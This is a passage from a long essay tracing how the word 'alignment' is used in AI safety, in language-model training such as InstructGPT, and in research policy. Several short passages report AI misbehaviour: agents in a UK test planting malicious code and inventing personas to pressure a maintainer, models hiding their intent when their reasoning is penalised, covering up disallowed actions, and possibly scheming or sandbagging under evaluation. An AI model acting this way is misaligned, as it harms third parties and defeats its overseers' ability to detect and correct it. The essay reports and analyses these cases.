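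He estimated that work on how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective. He made clear that these figures were guesses, and someone with different estimates could accept his definition and still spend a career on Dai's problems. The narrow sense is more useful for dividing up research, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a system is fine, since the hospital that ran out of insulin had a system that was aligned in this sense.

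### Control, safety and benefit

Bostrom used the term "control problem", and Christiano explained how it differs from alignment. People who work on control try to cope with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's, while people who work on alignment try to prevent that difference. For example, the hospital system that wants more computers is under control but isn't aligned.

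"AI safety" has the opposite fault of covering too much. In a 2023 discussion, one participant complained that it often meant self-driving cars, and said the only short phrase they could find for technical work on preventing human extinction was the half-serious "AIdontkilleveryoneism". Another researcher used "safety" more narrowly than most people would expect. In this sense, a murderer deliberately using an advanced AI to kill everyone would not count as a safety failure, just as people who work on nuclear weapons safety try to prevent accidents rather than authorised launches.

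Russell increasingly preferred "beneficial". In January 2015 he drafted an open letter that called for research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for the accompanying funding. For a while he used both terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, wrote in 2016 that his new centre at Berkeley would study "value alignment" and work towards "provably beneficial AI". In slides from the following January, Russell (2017) proposed to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", though he still wrote that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values.

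He gave a likely reason for the change in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), where he said the phrase "value alignment" may have misled people. He did not want to build machines with the same values as humans. A robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting it. He also didn't think anyone could put the right objective into a machine, because people don't fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he didn't know whether he would like it.

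Russell therefore wanted machines that account for their uncertainty about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 90% chance that its owner would be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance that the box holds her late father's letters, which would make the result worth −40. Interrupting her to ask subtracts 1.

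- **Throw them out:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- **Ask first:** 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

The robot asks because she will stop it if the letters are there. If it were certain she wanted the papers gone, it would assign an expected value of 10 to acting and 9 to asking, so it would never ask. Similarly, an uncertain robot has a reason to let its owner switch it off, since she would presumably do so only if it was about to do something she disliked.

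The argument depends on the owner giving the right answer and on the robot being uncertain enough. If the robot were 99.9% sure that she would be pleased, it would expect about 9.95 from acting and 8.99 from asking, so it would throw the box out without asking, even though it might be wrong.

"Alignment" is not a very good word for this. It suggests things that already point the same way, like aligned wheels, but Russell's robot doesn't know exactly what its owner wants and has to keep checking. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) said that machines of this kind would be more "robust, controllable, and deferential". He still used a form of the word there, describing fixed objectives as "misaligned with human benefit".

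By the end of 2020, Christiano's blog, the Alignment Forum and Brian Christian's book all had "alignment" in their names. Work posted on the Forum counted as alignment research whichever definition its author preferred, and Dai later cited the Forum's name as a reason not to narrow the word to Christiano's sense. Russell's changes of vocabulary made little difference. When he discussed his book about "the problem of control" on the *AI Alignment Podcast*, the host described it as a book about the alignment problem. A few months later, Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) called him "an influential voice on the alignment problem". The word's vagueness probably helped it spread, since people could join the field without agreeing on what the field was.

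### Aiming a system and choosing the aim

One forum contributor suggested replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether that is good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. In the contributor's Twitter polls, people split about evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. The contributor compared the field to a department of "Gud Car Studies" that lumped together engineers who design engines and programmers who write navigation software. The contributor also argued that research on aimability is easier to measure and publish, so unless goalcraft had its own name, the choice of goals might be left to whoever was unscrupulous enough to take it.

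These names would have prevented much of the argument between Dai and Christiano. But the comparison with cars assumes that people can build the engine first and decide where to drive later. Gabriel calls the equivalent assumption about AI the "simple thesis", and doubts it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the greatest total good. Rights are harder to fit in, because they limit what anyone may do to a person, even when violating them would increase the total good. If Gabriel is correct, developers make some values easier to install than others when they choose a training method, perhaps without noticing.

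Gabriel also asks whose values an AI should have. If it learns values from human behaviour, as Russell proposed, somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel. A machine also cannot work out what people ought to do just by observing what they do, since they may all be mistaken.

Russell had often heard the question. In *Human Compatible*, he quoted a critic who asked what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right to decide. Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell returned to that passage after Gardels wrote that people share no single conception of the good life with which to align AI. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field thought there was a universal set of values to put into the machine. By "value" he had meant how desirable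 anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and he now preferred to speak of preferences to avoid the confusion. A machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, even if that required billions of models, and Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles.

He suggested that when people's preferences conflict, a simple system could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. If a decision affected only Chinese people or only Americans, it would reflect that group's preferences. If it affected both, the system would have to make trade-offs, as the United Nations or anyone else would.

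This is a good answer to the charge that engineers want to impose their own way of life, but a weaker one to Gabriel, because adding up utilities is itself a moral principle that somebody has to choose. Suppose a thousand people would each gain 1 unit of utility from an all-night festival, and a sick neighbour would lose 600. The festival would raise total utility by 400, but a right to sleep would forbid it. Russell himself said that your right to life trumps another person's religious belief that you should die, and that it does so "every time". A plain sum can't guarantee that, since enough believers could outweigh one life. He concluded that there must be an upper bound on the weight such beliefs receive, but somebody would have to set it, and the believers would object.

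Russell thought this mattered less than his critics supposed. He reasoned that moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so machines could resolve most of them wrongly without causing a catastrophe, and that whether the human race should survive is not a dilemma. That is a good reason to work on survival first. But a system serving billions of people would settle many smaller conflicts every day, by a rule that most of those people had no part in choosing.

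## How "alignment" came to describe the training of language models

Before Russell and MIRI took up the word "alignment", researchers in machine translation were using it to mean matching the words of a text with the words of its translation. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began building translation programs that learned from documents available in two languages, such as the debates of the Canadian parliament. Nobody had marked which French word corresponded to which English one, so the programs had to infer the matches.

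### Matching words with words

Consider an English sentence and its French translation:

- The black cat is not sleeping.
- Le chat noir ne dort pas.

In "Le chat noir ne dort pas" and "The black cat is not sleeping", "le" matches "the", "chat" matches "cat", and "noir" matches "black". The last two matches cross because French puts the colour after the noun. "Ne" and "pas" both match "not", and "dort" matches "is sleeping". If we number the English words 1 to 6 and allow each French word only one partner, the alignment is 1, 3, 2, 5, 6, 5, which leaves "is" without a partner. A program can find such matches by counting how often words appear in paired sentences. Over thousands of sentences, "chat" tends to appear in the French when "cat" appears in the English, and "noir" tends to appear when "black" does.

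In September 2014, researchers described a neural network that learned to align and translate at the same time. For each French word it produced, it gave every word in the English sentence a weight, so words could match to different degrees. This technique, later called attention, became the basis of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most large language models have used since.

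Language models therefore owe a good deal to a method for aligning words, but the phrase "aligning a language model" has a different origin. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did much to establish this newer sense in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They took it from research on AI safety, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues as part of the background. A course note, 1Cademy's *Evolution of the Term 'Alignment' in NLP*, instead presents the two senses as stages in the history of one term.

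The two senses also involve different relations. Aligning two finished texts only records which parts correspond, whereas aligning a model changes it to meet a standard. The older use may have made the word sound familiar to language researchers, but the two senses seem otherwise unrelated.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which made it good at continuing a text but bad at following instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. This was a sensible prediction, since a web page with one writing exercise often has several.

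Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that models which produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text "are not aligned with their users". They also called the objective of predicting the next word "misaligned". Russell had applied the word to objectives too, but he was worried about machines that pursue a bad objective with great skill, whereas GPT-3's answer was only useless.

They trained GPT-3 further in three steps and called the result InstructGPT:

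1. About forty contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a program that scores answers. The gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a lead of 1 point means about 73%.
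3. The researchers trained the model from step 1 to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

They added the penalty because the score is only a proxy for a good answer.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. It had no such advantage without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias.

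### How "aligned" became something to measure

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the definition of alignment had "historically been a vague and confusing topic". They wanted a model to act according to its user's intentions. For practical purposes, they adopted a definition from Askell and colleagues, under which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

They then had to turn these adjectives into questions people could answer. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which they could not determine, so they measured whether its statements were true. They first asked the contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. Instead, they asked about specific faults, such as whether the answer contained violence or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. In practice, "aligned"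 came to mean that the contractors liked a model's answers and found few of the listed faults in them.

Christiano co-wrote the paper, but his 2018 definition concerned what an AI is *trying* to do, which these measurements don't test. A model that gave good answers only because it expected someone to check them would have scored the same as one that was trying to help.

Ouyang and colleagues openly stated whose preferences they had used. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed the researchers' written instructions. The requests came largely from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system aligned with everyone's preferences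 at once.

InstructGPT's developers also had to choose between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness when these conflicted. During training they put helpfulness first. In most cases the resulting models did what the user asked even if it could cause harm, which the developers described as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

The final stage of training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. It made the model worse at some standard tests, an effect the researchers called an "alignment tax", but they removed most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. Russell had hoped that AI researchers would come to treat alignment as an intrinsic part of their subject. Companies have done so for this kind of alignment because few customers would pay for a model that answers a request for a story with more requests, but they have much less commercial reason to care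 about faults that customers can't see.

Ouyang and colleagues knew they were changing the emphasis. They preferred improving existing systems to "focusing abstractly" on systems that did not exist yet, and admitted that they were not directly addressing problems that arise only with superhuman AI. But the newer sense of "alignment" does descend from the older one, since, as they pointed out, several proposals for aligning such AI relied on training with human feedback, which Christiano and others had developed for simulated robots and Atari games.

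After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people began to talk about alignment. According to *Scopes of Alignment* (2025), companies that build leading models now typically use the word to mean training them to follow instructions and to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### Three conceptions of alignment

The older senses persisted. Jha and colleagues sort current usage into three conceptions of alignment, which differ on both what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with.

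| Conception | What is aligned | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behaviour of a model | Its developers' intentions | A model invents a source when summarising a report |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An outside standard of what is good for society | A recommender gets its clicks and leaves its users addicted |
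| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, very capable AI | Goals that don't lead it to take over | A system hides its real aim until nobody can stop it |

InstructGPT falls under task reliability in this scheme. That is mostly right, though OpenAI also tested it for toxicity and bias, which are social concerns as much as performance concerns.

Jha and colleagues define task reliability so that a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. The hospital system that forecast badly and ran out of insulin is misaligned by this definition, although it was aligned in Christiano's sense, which leaves out competence.

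A reader of an earlier essay objected to calling task reliability "alignment" for a different reason. The reader argued that only something with goals can be aligned with a person's goals, and that an axe isn't aligned with the woodcutter just because it cuts down trees. This was a reasonable objection to calling GPT-3 aligned or misaligned, but it is weaker for the models of 2026, which carry out long tasks by themselves and sometimes do things nobody asked for.

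### Do the conceptions conflict?

Jha and colleagues argue that work that advances alignment in one sense can hinder it in another. Their main example is hallucination, a model's tendency to state invented claims as fact. Reducing it makes a model more reliable at its tasks and limits the misinformation that reaches the public. But it also makes the model more competent, which worries people who fear an AI takeover. A model with a more accurate picture of its own situation might scheme more effectively against the people overseeing it, or do badly on purpose when they test it for dangerous abilities.

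Jha and colleagues argue that somebody still has to decide what to test for, even if the conceptions of alignment rarely conflict in practice. They acknowledge that developers can filter prejudiced and dangerous material out of a model's training data in the same way, without making the model much less useful, and that outside tests can look for several kinds of fault. But the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating the conceptions, so a regulator who wants to know whether a model can copy itself to other computers could end up with an audit of its demographic biases.

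That is a problem of unclear instructions and limited budgets, which a regulator could solve by ordering both audits. The argument about hallucination is also still a conjecture, and Jha and colleagues propose measuring whether the effect exists. They cite better evidence for another case. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that if developers penalise a model for objectionable thoughts in its written reasoning, the model may learn "to hide its intent" and go on misbehaving, becoming more dangerous even as its visible output improves.

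Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal of alignment can cover all three conceptions, since a step towards one can be a step away from another. This doesn't follow, because a drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and doctors still regard both organs as part of a patient's health. But the conflict does make "this improves alignment" about as informative as "this is good for you", so a careful person would ask which conception of alignment is meant.

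They are more persuasive about the source of the disagreement. Almost nobody wants AI to take over, so researchers who ignore the possibility must think it unlikely. These researchers disagree with their colleagues about facts, and a discussion of values won't settle that.

### Critics of the newer sense

Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, distinguish four senses of alignment in work on language models: the technical sense from sequence modelling, judging a model's outputs by ethical standards, bringing in outside values through further training, and preventing an existential catastrophe. They see the ethics of alignment as an attempt to bridge two kinds of norm. A model learns what *is* usual in its training text, for instance that nurses are mostly women, and its developers then steer it towards what they think *ought* to be.

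They complain that this reduces ethics to control. If the question is always how to prevent unintended behaviour, they argue, people become less able to make broader ethical judgements, or political decisions about how to live with AI. Suppose a council replaces its housing officers with a chatbot. Alignment training can make the chatbot accurate and polite, but it does not address whether tenants should have to plead with a chatbot. They are right about that limit, but it is harder to show that the word "alignment" stops councillors from asking the question, and Ouyang and colleagues did discuss whose preferences should count.

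Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024), in *The problem of alignment*, describe alignment as a set of mechanisms that "impose a normative model of morality" on algorithms. To study norms of language as well as morals, they asked ChatGPT to edit fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and examined how it removed language that it treated as anomalous. Training favors a "green" sea over Joyce's "snotgreen" one because the model learns which words usually go together and developers then train it to please ordinary customers.

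An editor's job is to correct things, so the experiment can't easily separate the effect of alignment training from the effect of the request. A human copy editor who had never heard of Joyce might have done the same. Hristova and colleagues also point out that the influence goes in both directions, because users learn to phrase their requests to suit the model. Most definitions of AI alignment leave out this adaptation by users.

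*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes "alignment" as an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word with no fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. For example, a politician might promise "change" to voters who want opposite changes. The paper lists some of the things researchers have wanted to align AI with, including people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations and goals. Few people would object to any of these in general, but when a company hires contractors to rate answers, someone has to decide what the contractors should look for.

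Kirk and colleagues describe two decisions researchers make when they ask contractors to compare answers. Researchers can ask which answer is better, or ask about named qualities such as honesty. They can also define these terms in detail or leave the contractors to interpret them. If the terms are defined in detail, a contractor who disagrees with the others has probably made a mistake, but otherwise the disagreement is evidence of how people differ. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and it matters a good deal whether the remaining disagreements were careless mistakes or real differences of opinion. Kirk and colleagues found that an earlier paper by Ziegler and colleagues called judging summaries subjective and, on the same page, treated disagreement about them as "noise".

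*Scopes of Alignment* repeats the charge that "alignment" is empty and quotes some jokes about it, including one by Lipton that alignment research now covers "the entire history of technology". The joke is fair, but calling the word empty exaggerates. Hardly anyone calls a model better aligned because it has become faster or cheaper. The word still implies agreement with something that people want or ought to want, but without specifying what, and speakers can take advantage of that. A company may mean that its model follows instructions while the public takes it to mean that the model is safe.

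### In defence of a loose word

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), an essay based partly on Jha's ideas, listed six problems that people call "the alignment problem". They include preventing an AI takeover, getting AI to perform tasks reliably, making its reasoning intelligible, and protecting people's ability to run their own lives. Grietzer thought that a single name encouraged people to pick one of these problems and assume that solving it would solve the others. Researchers at Berkeley, for example, had concentrated on teaching AI what people value. But we treat our friends well without knowing everything they care about, and a system could understand our values perfectly without caring about them.

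A reader defended the broad label by comparing it with "ethics". Someone who studies ethics may be designing rules for allocating donated organs or asking whether moral claims can be true. The label still narrows down the subject, and nobody proposes abolishing it. A reply defending the essay said that the trouble starts when people talk past each other. A workshop at a major machine learning conference had used "alignment" mostly to mean task reliability, which some people in AI safety dismiss as ordinary product development under a safer-sounding name.

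People who feared superhuman AI and people who wanted a working product could both develop the technique used to train InstructGPT under the name "alignment", and both benefited from it. They might have cooperated anyway, but sharing a word presumably made it easier for them to hire each other and read each other's papers.

The comparison with ethics works for the name of a field, but less well for the description of a product. "She works on alignment" can safely be vague, because the listener can ask what she does. Vagueness is riskier in "This model is aligned," because somebody may rely on that claim when giving the model access to their bank account.

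### Usage in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 AAAI, whose symposium had included Shapiro and Shachter's paper 23 years earlier, invited submissions for a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 conference. AAAI wrote in the call that the "goals and actions" of AI systems should be aligned with human values. Language Log reproduced the call, and one reader complained that the people who deploy AI need aligning more than the systems do. The call's eight topics include modelling people's preferences, defending systems against malicious users, government regulation, superintelligence, and involving the public in choosing the values. This range covers all three of Jha and colleagues' conceptions and is close to outcome alignment, Yudkowsky's broad sense. The call also includes "control", which Christiano had distinguished from alignment.

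The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used "alignment" more narrowly in 2026. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test that summer, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute distinguished people who deliberately misuse models from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope". The institute planned to examine the incident as a matter of both cybersecurity and alignment.

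The alignment question is presumably why the agents did harmful things that nobody had authorised. This is narrower than the AAAI call, because it leaves out misuse, and it is separate from the question of competence. For example, a model might attack a stranger's project during a test but, when researchers ask it separately, answer that such an attack would be harmful. Its fault is not ignorance, because it can judge the attack correctly.

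If a later version of that model attacked less often, it might have become better behaved, or only better at recognising a test. Task reliability doesn't show which is true as long as the output looks good, but someone who fears a takeover would want to know before trusting the model with anything important.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, uses "misaligned behavior" for conduct such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team also wants to detect "unverbalized misalignment", which a model doesn't reveal in its answers or its written reasoning. Such misalignment can exist before any bad output appears. Lindsey adds that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which brings the meaning of "alignment" back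 towards Christiano's question about what an AI is trying to do. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had set such questions aside because the model was a black box. Lindsey's team now examines the activity inside models, though its methods are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Anthropic uses both senses. Its page about its alignment team says the team aims to keep models "helpful, honest, and harmless", the formula that InstructGPT's makers had adopted. Anthropic has also published an "alignment assessment" of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, which is more like an accident investigation. Lindsey also writes of how training will shape "model alignment", as if alignment were a property that a model has by itself. The phrase doesn't specify whom the model is aligned with, but Lindsey calls the actions that models covered up "disallowed",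 and presumably the developers disallowed them.

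## Aligning research itself with human needs

Research funders also use "alignment" to mean getting scientists to study and build what people need. This use comes closest to the question that Bacon and the atomic scientists asked. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this aim is so hard to achieve, though he wrote of "control" rather than "alignment".

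### Collingridge's dilemma

People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that they usually lack one or the other. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but can't tell what it will do. By the time they find out, factories, laws and habits depend on it. Evgeny Morozov, who chose this dilemma as his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge's summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is apparent, change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Wiener's bottle manufacturer, who learned too late that he should have stopped production, had the same problem on a smaller scale.

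Chlorofluorocarbons are a good example of the dilemma. Around 1930, manufacturers could have chosen another refrigerant at little cost, but nobody knew what these chemicals would do in the upper atmosphere. Two chemists worked it out in 1974, when people all over the world were already using the chemicals in fridges and spray cans. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, so a technology can be controlled late, though it helped that industry could develop substitutes.

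Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's dilemma less well. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but companies sold it for cars until 2021. The doctors knew about the danger in time but couldn't overrule the people who were making money. The dilemma describes a common difficulty, but solving it would still leave the question of who has the power to act.

Collingridge didn't think the answer was to predict better. He wanted people to make decisions they could reverse or correct later, and to watch for the things that make a technology rigid, such as large scale, long lead times and competition. Suppose a town can heat its houses from one large plant, worth 10 to the town if all goes well, or from many small boilers, worth 8. If the fuel turns out to be harmful, replacing the plant will cost 50 and adapting the boilers 5. With a probability *p* of such a surprise, the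 two choices are worth:

- **Large plant:** 10 − 50*p*
- **Small boilers:** 8 − 5*p*

The boilers are better whenever *p* is above 2/45, or about 4.4%. The town only has to think that the chance of something going wrong is higher than that, without foreseeing what it will be. Collingridge was writing about ignorance, where nobody can put a figure on *p*, but people can often be confident that it exceeds a low threshold. The flexible choice leaves the town 2 worse off whenever nothing goes wrong, and a town competing with its neighbours may not want to accept that loss.

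Collingridge called a decision that people can correct "corrigible". Soares and colleagues later applied the same word to AI systems. It is an ordinary if uncommon English word, so they may not have taken it from him.

### Responsible research and innovation

European officials tried to influence research earlier, while projects were still easy to change, through an approach they called responsible research and innovation (RRI). According to de Saille (2015), its supporters generally agreed that innovation should be aligned to social needs, that researchers should respond as the effects of their work become clearer, and that the public should take part in two-way consultation. The European Commission made RRI a policy framework in 2012 and built it into Horizon 2020, the research programme that began in January 2014.

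The Rome conference met that November. CORDIS's *Science, Innovation and Society* (2014), the Commission's announcement of the event, described RRI as "a package aiming to better engage society in research". The surviving "final draft" of the *Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* is dated 21 November. Research Professional News reported that the Italian presidency announced the signing on the same day, and the Commission published the declaration on the 25th.

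Russell's essay on value alignment is dated 14 November, a week before the declaration. The Commission can't have taken the word from him, because it was already describing RRI in 2012 as a way to align research with society's values, needs and expectations. There is also no sign that Russell took it from the Commission. He wanted AI researchers to change their field's purpose, which is close to what the Rome participants wanted from scientists generally, but he used "aligned" to describe the machines those researchers would build.

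The participants wrote that nobody could win acceptance for a technology "by way of good marketing only", and that people outside research should take part early and throughout. They also listed as a benefit of RRI that it "reassures society about embracing innovative products and services". The declaration therefore leaves some doubt about whether research should adjust to society, as when a company drops a product after consulting the public, or society should adjust to research, as when a company consults people until they stop objecting.

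A British case shows how funders can put the idea into practice. Around 2010, British funders backed a project on whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth. The engineers planned to test a balloon and hose by spraying water from a kilometre up. Before allowing the test, the main funder had a panel review it.

1. The panel was satisfied that the test would be safe and legal.
2. It asked the researchers to think harder about where the technology might lead, and to find out what the public and other interested groups thought of it.
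3. The funder postponed the test while they did so.
4. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent application. The laboratory work went on.

A review that looked only at direct effects would have approved the test, since the water was harmless. The panel also considered the technology's later uses while it was still easy to change course, as Collingridge would have wanted. It is hard to say whether the panel made the right decision, because nobody knows what the test would have led to.

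### What the evaluations found

*The EU Promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in Principle*, an assessment of RRI in Horizon 2020, found that practice fell short of the policy. The part of Horizon 2020 devoted to science and society received only about €460 million out of nearly €80 billion, or 0.6%, and the EU did not renew it as a separate part of the next programme. The small budget doesn't prove neglect, since the Commission meant RRI to influence all the other parts too, but it gave the officials who cared most about RRI little to bargain with.

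One explanation, from the online encyclopedia of European history EHNE, is that people discussed RRI separately from the economic demands on research, then tried to carry it out through institutions legally bound to pursue the EU's economic goals. If an official there has to choose between a profitable battery and one developed through careful consultation, the institution's mandate favors the profitable one.

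Evaluators also have trouble measuring success. The Rome participants asked funders to monitor the "RRI performance" of research organisations, and asked those organisations to include RRI criteria when assessing their staff. A university can count public meetings more easily than it can tell whether they led to research that people needed more. If it promotes scientists for holding meetings, they will hold them whether or not the research better meets people's needs. The insurance company Steven Kerr described made the same mistake when it rewarded attendance while hoping for good work.

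### Can anyone plan useful discoveries?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that people who try to steer science towards social ends can only damage it, because science advances by unpredictable steps and its practical benefits are even harder to predict. There is plenty of evidence for this unpredictability. For example, mathematicians studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before anyone used them to protect bank payments, and a committee choosing research to meet society's needs would have had no reason to fund that work.

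But funders never have enough money for every project, so they still have to choose. They can keep part of the budget for research with no known use and direct the rest. Development is also easier to plan than discovery. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin by accident in 1928, but it took a deliberate programme during the Second World War to produce enough of it to treat soldiers. The balloon test was closer to development, since everyone involved knew what the equipment was for. Polanyi's argument is a good reason not to demand a social benefit from every project, but it doesn't show that funders should ignore the obvious uses of the projects they pay for.

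Another objection is that "society" has no single set of needs to align research with. Supporters of RRI can answer that this is why they consult people, and that elected governments already settle such disagreements whenever they pass a budget. That is fair, but only people with enough time attend consultations, and those who lose the argument still have their needs. However carefully it consults, a funder can claim only that its research is aligned with the priorities the participants agreed on, not that it is aligned with society.

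Some funders avoid part of this problem by naming a smaller group. The Coalition for Aligning Science runs programmes on particular conditions, including Aligning Research to Impact Autism. Mark Liberman, who sat on its advisory committee, wrote on Language Log that AAAI's call for papers on AI alignment had reminded him of it. He had come across both uses in his own work but didn't suggest that either came from the other.

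A programme on autism has a clearer beneficiary than "society", though autistic people disagree about what they need. Some want treatments, while others would rather have research on schools, jobs and services than on genes. "Aligning" can also refer to the funders. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Aligning for Impact* is a collaboration between funders around the world who want their money to produce more valuable research. It starts from the premise that funders make little use of decades of work on measuring the impact of research. The funders are trying to fit their decisions to the evidence, and perhaps to one another's decisions.

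### The Fields medallists' complaint

The two uses appeared together in September 2026. On the 8th, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. Mathematicians had offered $1 million prizes for this and six other problems in 2000. On the 11th, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that the goals of AI companies were "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians, and described this as part of "broader alignment issues" affecting other professions and society as a whole.

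Tao's signature was notable because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Within a week, more than 7,000 people had added their names.

The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Their argument was about why anyone wanted the solutions:

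1. The main goal of mathematics is "conceptual understanding and insight".
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook.
3. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.
4. AI companies treat it as a benchmark and announce solutions in a rush, without time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.
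5. If people forget what the proxy was for, they may damage the understanding it used to measure.

The second step explains why the proxy worked for so long. A person could hardly solve a hard problem without understanding something new, so rewarding solutions also produced understanding. But an AI system can produce the solution without anyone understanding more than before.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, gave a charming example of what people learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, and looked at whether the difference between neighbouring cubes could itself be a cube. He probably did something like this:

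| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always ends in a constant row, whose value is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it in class. Yet Gowers refused to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says that mathematicians differ in what they care about. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, lean towards valuing understanding because it helps them solve problems. He didn't want to tell a large part of his profession that its temperament was wrong.

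This is the objection about "society" on a smaller scale. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) wrote that mathematicians have no consensus on their goals. If he is right, the companies can't be misaligned with the goals of "the mathematical community" as a whole, but they could still be misaligned with something most mathematicians share. Gowers agreed with much of the letter and thought the field was facing a crisis.

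### Who chose the proxy?

Other critics thought the mathematicians had only themselves to blame. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, pointed out that they had chosen the problems, offered the prizes and never excluded computers. He also noted that nobody published a sad letter when Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven alone in 2002. That comparison is weak, because other mathematicians spent several years working through Perelman's proof, which is what the signatories want to happen. But Gans is right about the incentives. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, added that universities judge people by their lists of publications, so it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He was also not surprised that companies had commercial goals.

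Doğan's essay appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), beside one by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. Nguyen argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He compared problem-solving to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now done by satellite, a change nobody mourns. But sailors wanted the skill only to learn where they were, so the comparison suits an engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true, but not someone who wants to know *why* it is true.

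Litt thought a machine that writes beautiful expositions and chooses questions people find interesting still wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, because people would have to study what it wrote. In *数学界的游戏规则被彻底改变了*, an interview by 丁 and 舒 (2026) for a Chinese business newspaper, June Huh, one of the signatories, said that even mathematicians, who can usually prove that an answer is correct, find that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding. He thought people should be more careful still in fields where quality is harder to check.

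### What is aligned, and who can correct it?

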